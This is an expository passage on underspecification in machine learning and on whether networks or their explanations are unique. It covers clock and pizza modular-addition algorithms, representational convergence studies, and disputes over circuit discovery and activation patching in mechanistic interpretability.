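In the 2021 comment on Breiman's essay, D'Amour presents underspecification as the Rashomon effect in practical systems. D'Amour realized only after finishing the 2020 study that Breiman had run a smaller version of the same experiment by retraining a small network 100 times. D'Amour argues that ties in accuracy between models matter even to people who only want to automate a task, such as translation or credit scoring, because they may need a model that works on damaged inputs or ignores a person's gender. This argument extends Cox's warning about changed conditions.

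Breiman's partial remedy was to average the models' predictions. In the 2020 study, averaging many copies of ResNet-50 improved accuracy on ordinary pictures and usually on stress tests too. But on pixelated pictures, the average of all 50 copies was less accurate than the best single copy. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend using stress tests that match the intended use to choose among equally accurate models, or averaging only the models that pass.

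Choosing a model becomes harder with each added requirement, because a network that did well on one stress test often did no better than average on another. If half the models pass each of five unrelated tests, only about one in 32 passes all five, and a developer with ten models will probably have none that do. The developer also has to know in advance which conditions to test.

Another remedy is to build the requirement into the training. When the researchers removed the time of day from the kidney network's inputs, its held-out performance stayed the same, as one would expect if accurate predictions had never depended on it. They call this result preliminary, but also cite work by Webster and colleagues that reduced gender associations in BERT with little or no loss of accuracy. Other requirements can reduce held-out accuracy. A network that had to ignore the surgical ink, for example,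 would lose a feature that does predict the labels in its training data.

Some newer methods search for equally accurate models that rely on different features. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines these "diversification" methods, which are meant for training data that several features explain equally well. In the invented town, they could produce both the lift model and the balcony model, but somebody would still need other data to choose between them. D'Amour's remedies include better data collection, clearer requirements and more use of expert knowledge.

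## Whether networks trained on the same task compute it the same way

Two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently. Comparing their weights doesn't show whether they do, because networks with quite different weights can compute exactly the same function.

### Differences in weights that do not matter

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that replace negative values with zero.

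| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, x) | max(0, x − 1) | 2h₁ − 3h₂ | 1 |
| Units swapped | max(0, x − 1) | max(0, x) | −3h₁ + 2h₂ | 1 |
| One unit rescaled | max(0, 10x) | max(0, x − 1) | 0.2h₁ − 3h₂ | 1 |
| Average of the first two | max(0, x − 0.5) | max(0, x − 0.5) | −0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ | −1.5 |

The first three networks have the same output for every x. Swapping the units along with their weights only changes their order, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Rescaling doesn't change the output either, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancel out.

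The last row shows that averaging the weights of the first two networks without matching their units produces a different function, even though the two networks compute the same one. Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method by Ainsworth and colleagues, reorders the units of one trained network to match another's. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites this method as evidence that networks of the same design often end up in the same region of low loss, apart from the order of their units. The result doesn't apply to networks of different designs.

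Another line of work, known as convergent learning, compares what the units respond to. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), early studies of networks trained from different seeds found that single units rarely match one to one, but groups of units carry much the same information. For example, if two units in one network compute u and v, and two in another compute u + v and u − v, no unit has a counterpart, but half the sum of the second pair is u and half their difference is v. Later work partly corrected the finding about single units. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models.

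Researchers can also join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted linear layer, a method called model stitching. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together networks trained on different photo collections without losing much performance, and found early layers more interchangeable than later ones. But Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite two 2025 studies in which networks worked alike although their internal representations did not match. A successful stitch shows that the later layers can use the information they receive, but not that both networks computed it in the same way.

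### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a good test case because it is simple enough for researchers to work out a network's whole algorithm. It means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with p = 59. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have an attention layer that sets how much each input contributes to the next step.

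Many of these networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. Zhong and colleagues found two ways that networks compute the sum from two such points.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, for instance

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

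Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite "pizza slices" the midpoint is in. The score is

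|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour dial with 30° per hour, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two positions, which is about a quarter of the way from the center to the edge, at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle also gives 30°.

Doubling an angle does not require multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. Two simple units can compute each absolute value as max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The approximation is crude (at 22.5° it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71), and the trained networks used a more complicated version.

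The pizza algorithm is inaccurate for numbers opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. The networks reduce these errors by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. A clock network with three circles was 100% accurate.

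They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetry measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the positions of the two inputs. It should be 100% for the pizza algorithm, where only the midpoint matters. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, because the score contains a factor that depends on a − b.

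| | Typical pizza network | Typical clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | learned |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues found further evidence when they isolated single circles in the pizza network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

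Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions to see which algorithm each mix favored. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the clock algorithm, and those with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become clocks. The researchers suggest this is because extra width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention. Some networks may have used both algorithms, on different circles. All these networks were 100% accurate on held-out pairs, so ordinary testing could not have revealed the difference.

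Most of the trained networks did not clearly use either the clock or the pizza algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study.

### One algorithm or two

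McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single, more abstract one, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

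In the networks, each value of k gives a different circular order of the numbers. A typical unit in the first layer after attention is active only when the correct answer belongs to a group of neighbors in one of these orders. Units with different values of k narrow down the answer together, much as the two remainders do. For modulus n and m different values of k, the total score of a candidate c is roughly

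Σ cos(2πk(c − a − b)/n).

The correct answer gets the full score of 1 from every term, while a wrong answer that scores well in one term usually scores badly in another. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on how many values of k are enough to separate the correct answer from the others. By their formula, when n is 59, six random values give at least a 95% chance that the correct answer beats every other by 10% of its own score. When n is 5,900, nine values are enough for the same guarantee.

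In experiments on networks with up to four layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the units' inputs with fitted waves of this kind. Accuracy did not fall across a wide range of training settings, in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. This is good evidence that the abstract description fits many networks, but it doesn't show that the clock and the pizza are the same at a more detailed level. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

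Whether two networks compute the sum the same way therefore depends on the level of description. All the networks give the same answers, and all those that fit the abstract description narrow down the answer by combining several circular orders. But in Zhong and colleagues' account, some multiply coordinates while others average points. A more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. For instance, it would not predict that a pizza network gives the correct answer a low score when the two inputs are nearly opposite.

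In a second, stronger reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, occurs naturally in these networks. They model the input of each first-layer unit as the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. If the two waves start at the same point in their cycles, the inputs to a group of such units always form a disc, which is the pizza. If the starting points are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, so the clock's circle cannot arise in either case.

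They checked this on hundreds of trained networks. Networks with constant or learned attention formed the disc, while networks without attention, which received the two numbers' positions side by side, formed a torus. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues published formed the disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of its units.

This undermines the claim that the two designs learn completely different algorithms. But the shared disc doesn't by itself explain why gradient symmetry was 99% in one network and 33% in the other. Learned attention depends on the inputs, so two networks could form the same disc and still respond differently to a small change in one number. The torus networks also differ from the rest, since their units respond about equally strongly to all pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them in the same family because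 a disc is a flattened torus, and that grouping is again a choice about the level of description.

### Whether more capable models converge

Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a large model as completely as these small ones, so researchers compare which inputs different models represent as similar. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

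Huh and colleagues mainly compared two models by finding each item's ten nearest neighbors in each model and recording the share that the two lists had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks tended to be more alike. To compare language models with vision models, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and checked whether a vision model's neighbors for a picture matched a language model's neighbors for its caption. Better language models matched vision models more closely. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, well above the 0.01 expected by chance, but fewer than two neighbors in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether such a score indicates strong or weak alignment.

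They give several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training tends to favor simple solutions. If they are right, the variety of near-best models should shrink as models become more general. They also prove a result for an idealized world where every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption. There, for certain training methods, the similarity of two representations approaches

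log(P(a, b)/(P(a)·P(b))),

apart from a constant. This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance, and it is the same for pictures and captions. But real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the proof does not apply directly.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score as more similar just because of their size. Unrelated representations look more alike when they have many dimensions and there are few items to compare. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs of layers in which to find a lucky match, compared with 100 for two models with 10 layers each. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and calculated

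(observed score − threshold)/(1 − threshold),

where the threshold is a score that shuffled data exceed about 5% of the time. Negative results count as zero. On a standard measure that compares all the similarities at once, called centered kernel alignment, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbors it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

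Koepke and colleagues doubted even that, because ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and they may have little in common with the item if nothing closer is available. With more pictures, a vision model's nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the comparison set to 15 million pictures, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in similar tests, so agreement was still possible with the larger set. The overlap between pictures and captions stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% at every set size. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

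They also found that alignment leveled off in newer language models when ability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. By contrast, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the upward trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers report that a model of pictures and a model of text are much less alike than two models of the same kind of data.

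Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they test different things. Two models can agree about neighbors but not about distances, and a test that keeps the number of neighbors at ten as pictures are added measures agreement at ever shorter distances. They also question Gröger and colleagues' correction, which turned a rising trend into a falling one in one family of language models. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of each model alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the correction did not change the trend's direction, so they consider convergence in overall distances an open question.

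*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also offers evidence of convergence from comparing the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the neighbor comparison.

Models that represent their inputs in very similar ways may still compute their answers differently. The clock and pizza algorithms both start with numbers on a circle, so comparing them at that stage would not reveal how they differ. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights were more alike in how they represented their inputs than in how they reasoned about them. Untrained models with random weights were even more similar than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from their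 shared design.

### Policies that behave identically

Equally accurate models can still give different answers, but Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, required identical behavior. They trained 100 networks from different random seeds to imitate the same expert taxi driver in a simulation. The taxi had to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. A single run could succeed by luck, so they used a program that works out every situation a network can get into and the probability of each outcome. They found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five trips.

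Gross and colleagues then ranked each network's inputs by how strongly small changes in them affected its output. The rankings differed between networks, though often only slightly. In the examples they list, the input that marks the end of the task always came first, while the fuel level came second in some networks and third in others.

They next took five of the identically behaving networks and asked for more trips. The table shows the probability of completing them all.

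| Network | 5 trips (%) | 6 trips (%) | 7 trips (%) | 8 trips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Gross and colleagues attribute these failures to the internal differences, but they don't show that the rankings predict which network will fail. The networks behaved identically only in situations that arise during the five trips, but the rankings were based on averages over all situations in the training data, including ones these networks never reached. Some of the apparent internal difference may be a difference in behavior that the five-trip test could not reveal, which would make this another case of underspecification.

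### Comparing explanations without writing them down

Researchers who want to know whether two networks work alike usually have to explain each network first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids this. For networks A and B, it works as follows:

1. Make several variants of A by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task. Do the same for B.
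2. Check whether one variant of A is closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation turns one network's internal representations into the other's.
3. Repeat the comparison starting from a variant of B, then run both comparisons many times with new variants.

If A and B work the same way, a variant should be closer to its own group only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. The score is 0 if variants are always closer to their own group.

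Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count its contents, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

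Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

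The test saves researchers from writing out an algorithm, but they still have to find the parts of each network that matter, so they know which parts they can safely change. They also still have to choose a level of detail, which is the choice that divides the two accounts of modular addition, because Sun and Toneva define an explanation relative to that level. Sun and Toneva suggest that intermediate scores could measure broad similarity. The score of 0.43 among the sorting networks fits this, since they all sort the list but in different ways.

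## Whether one trained network has a single correct explanation

Breiman could not look inside nature's black box, so he judged models by their predictions. Researchers studying a trained network can read every weight, record each unit's output (its activation), and change any of these while the network runs. They therefore have one complete and correct account of the network, the list of all its multiplications and additions. Nobody can follow a list that long, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler algorithm that the network runs and for the parts that run it. They can test what the network does after any change, but that may not be enough to determine which simpler algorithm is the right one.

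### Two ways to explain a network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics and tested two strategies.

Some researchers first search for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that gives the same answers as the whole, and then work out what each unit in it computes. They judge a circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which it and the full network give different answers. An interpretation translates the units' activations into values, such as "yes" and "no", for the variables of an algorithm. It is consistent if translating the activations and then running the algorithm's next step gives the same result as running the network's next step and then translating.

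Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for the units that hold its intermediate values. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". A candidate algorithm might check whether at least one input is "yes" and whether both are, then answer "yes" if only the first is true. For two "yes" inputs it answers "no", but replacing its value for "both" with the value from a run where only one input is "yes" changes the answer to "yes".

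To check whether certain units hold the value for "both", researchers make the same swap in the network. They copy those units' activations from one run into the other, which is called an interchange intervention or activation patching, and see whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's did. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. The idea comes from the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

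### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR and tried every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no errors. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates such as "and" and "or", for a total of about 45,500. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where either one fitted. They found 159 with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

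For another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. One reason there are so many is that the interpretations allow only two values, while one unit in the first hidden layer has three activation levels: high if neither input is "yes", medium if exactly one is, and low if both are. A low cutoff groups the medium level with the high one, so the unit computes "not both", while a high cutoff groups it with the low one, so the unit computes "neither". An interpretation with three values would avoid this choice.

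The other reason is that some combinations of values never occur. In some of the interpretations, the output unit receives two signals that are never both "no". "Not the first signal" and "the second signal but not the first" therefore describe the unit equally well. A researcher could decide between the two descriptions by forcing both signals to "no" and seeing what the unit does. But this would put the network into a state that no input produces, and it is debatable whether its behavior there matters to how it computes XOR.

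Some of the rival algorithms are also nearly the same. Two that fitted this network were "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", which differ only in where the "not" appears. Sun and Toneva propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, which would merge such pairs.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used most of the network.

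Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. The counts probably fell because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so networks trained on a single gate may exaggerate the problem, although language models are also much larger.

In one larger test, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers, which have only ten units, including the three that feed into them. Each circuit can be attached to the unaltered earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many.

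Counting circuits can overstate the disagreement. If ten connections make no difference to the answers, including or omitting each one turns a single working circuit into 1,024 circuits, all with zero circuit error. The relevant number is how many circuits differ in the connections that affect the answers.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for several. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2, using sentences about, for example, John giving a drink to Mary. They looked for a small set of connections that completes such sentences correctly when all other connections are set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

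Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 that had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500, and both were 100% accurate. The circuits shared 96 connections, only about twice as many as expected by chance. After 20 searches, 11 connections were in every circuit. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task, all active when it runs normally.

Their own figures leave room for doubt. When they removed one circuit's connections and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained. The other circuit must therefore depend on the few connections the two share or on the rest of the network being switched off. They also prove that when a network has an enormous number of possible circuits, some will produce almost the same output because their contributions happen to add up to the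 same total. A search could then find circuits that can do the task but aren't how the model normally does it.

The 11 shared connections also matter more than their number suggests, because on their own they completed over 90% of the sentences correctly, and three of them alone completed 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three, the search could no longer find a circuit more than 80% accurate. But when they divided the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, the search found good circuits for each group without the three connections.

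Some of the multiplicity of explanations may come from treating several tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports this with evidence that a circuit can pass the usual tests while combining distinct mechanisms. It proposes grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly and finding a circuit for each group.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits work differently. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to repeat a word that had followed the same sequence of words earlier in the text. Circuits for rare words contained different connections from circuits for common words, and even repeated searches with equally common words gave different results.

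These differences hardly mattered. Connections that the search had found only for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. The 75 circuits are therefore probably different samples of the same few mechanisms, about one per model, although the tests could have missed differences inside a component.

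Other circuits do seem to be competing explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. The problem that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks therefore also occurs in real ones, but its severity depends on the model and the task. Comparing lists of connections is a poor way to measure it.

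### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

In larger networks, a single value is often spread over many units, so researchers use a mapping to recombine the activations before making any swaps. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a linear mapping under which the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping need not be linear. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

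- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

The reason is that an unrestricted mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. It can recover the original input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The match then reflects what the mapping can compute and provides little evidence about the network.

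The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also included Pythia models with random weights, which cannot complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, these models still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 100%. A linear mapping came close to that only in a fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training. This is a reason to prefer linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify the preference formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

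The nonlinear mapping passed a test on new sentences that used names from the training sentences, but it failed when the test sentences contained new names. The held-out cases used to evaluate a mapping therefore have to differ from the training cases in a relevant way, just as with an ordinary predictive model.

### The dispute over illusory directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that linear mappings can mislead too. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input x unchanged. It has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The table shows the effect of copying activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, either all of them or only along one direction, meaning a fixed combination of units.

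| What is copied | Change in the three units | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All three units | 4, 0, 4 | +4 |
| Unit 3 | 0, 0, 4 | +4 |
| Units 1 and 2 moving together | 2, 2, 0 | +4 |
| Units 1 and 2 moving oppositely | 2, −2, 0 | −4 |

In a small example network from Makelov and colleagues, unit 3 seems to carry the input to the output. Researchers can test this by copying unit 3's value from a run on a different input and checking how the output changes. Copying the value along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 has the same effect, even though unit 1 is not connected to the output and unit 2 is always zero in normal use. This happens because unit 1 differs between the two runs, and copying along the combined direction turns part of that difference into a nonzero value in unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the intervention creates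 a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

They found a similar case in GPT-2. Distributed alignment search found a direction in one layer that seemed to hold the order of the names. Copying only the activations' component along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the layer's entire activations increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, the search found a direction that passed the same test, so they did not reject the method altogether.

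In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the test also rejects good explanations. Units 2 and 3 can change in ways that cancel out in the output. Removing the part that cancels out from the direction of unit 3 and copying along the rest gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would also count as an illusion. They also noted that the direction in GPT-2 reversed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they would consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a direction still matters, because several components share the work and three with this effect would reliably change the answer.

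Wu and colleagues regard the supposed illusions as facts about how the network represents information. They argue that the small network can be seen as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. The last three rows of the table fit this description, since 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in this example, because a different choice of axes would reverse the roles. But they find it implausible that many successive layers of a real model would each contain two pathways that exactly cancel.

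Both sides know every weight of the small network and agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether pathways that always cancel are part of how the network computes. For GPT-2, the evidence favors Makelov and colleagues, because it would be odd for a layer to pass on the order of the names if copying the whole layer has almost none of the expected effect.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why copying part of a network's state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. It proves that the effects of copying along perpendicular directions approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole state. In the small network, which is linear, they add up exactly. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to pick such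 parts. In one example with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of maximizing its own effect, most of the excess disappeared. They suggest always reporting the whole-state effect for comparison. This check would flag the direction in GPT-2 but not the one in the small network, where units 1 and 2 together have exactly the same effect as all three.

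### Narrowing the choice

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal criteria. For example, an explanation would have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. An experiment by Chen and colleagues indicates how much stricter criteria might help. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the two least similar ones shared 6% of their combined connections. When circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the two least similar ones shared 34%, but the circuits were about 50% larger. Stricter criteria can thus reduce the number of explanations without leaving only one, and they may rule out every simple one. Makou and colleagues cite work in which many published circuits failed strict tests.

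Another way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites the philosopher Richard Swinburne's view that simplicity can be evidence that a theory is true, but describes how to measure simplicity in this field as an open question. How simple an explanation is depends partly on the vocabulary used. For example, a unit with three levels of activation is simple to describe as "the number of yeses" but awkward to describe with yes-or-no gates. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the smallest circuits, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

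Vilas and colleagues propose trusting an explanation more if it passes several kinds of test. This works best if the tests have different weaknesses. Circuit error and interchange intervention accuracy share a weakness, because both alter a running network and can put it into states that never occur in normal use.

Researchers can also report what the valid explanations have in common, much as model class reliance gives a range over all good models. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. The result still depends on how widely researchers search. Three connections in GPT-2 seemed essential for completing the sentences until Chen and colleagues searched separately for each order of the names.

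### Whether a single explanation is necessary

On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't need to be unique if people can use it to predict and control the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to make crude changes to a model's behavior, but not for someone who has to guarantee its performance.

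Successful control is a reasonable standard for many purposes, but it is weak evidence about how a network normally works. Makelov and colleagues show that copying activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small change in the weights. This may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers where the model didn't seem to store it. The edit could work by switching on an unused pathway.

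Two explanations that are equally useful now may also lead to different decisions later. The two descriptions of the XOR network's output unit agree for every input, but they imply different results if somebody disables the units that feed it. The choice of explanation can have legal consequences too. *Explanation Multiplicity* examines cases where a company files an explanation with a regulator and a different but equally defensible analysis could change the content of the filing.

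Philosophers of science call it contrastive underdetermination when the evidence fits several competing theories equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. In physics, one might still suspect that one version is closer to a hidden reality. But a network's weights are not hidden, so if two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, it is hard to say what either could be wrong about. Choosing between them is then a choice of description, arguably like choosing whether to write x or x − x + x.

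Most of the explanations in the XOR study have not met that standard. They predict the same results in the tests the researchers ran, but many would predict different results for other interventions, so further experiments could rule some out.

Pluralists accept several explanations of the same thing because the explanations answer different questions or leave out different details. For instance, the clock and pizza algorithms can both be correct at one level of detail, while a single abstract algorithm describes both kinds of network at another. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded this harmless variety by fixing both the question and the level of detail, so pluralism does not reconcile two explanations of an XOR network in which the same unit computes different logic gates.
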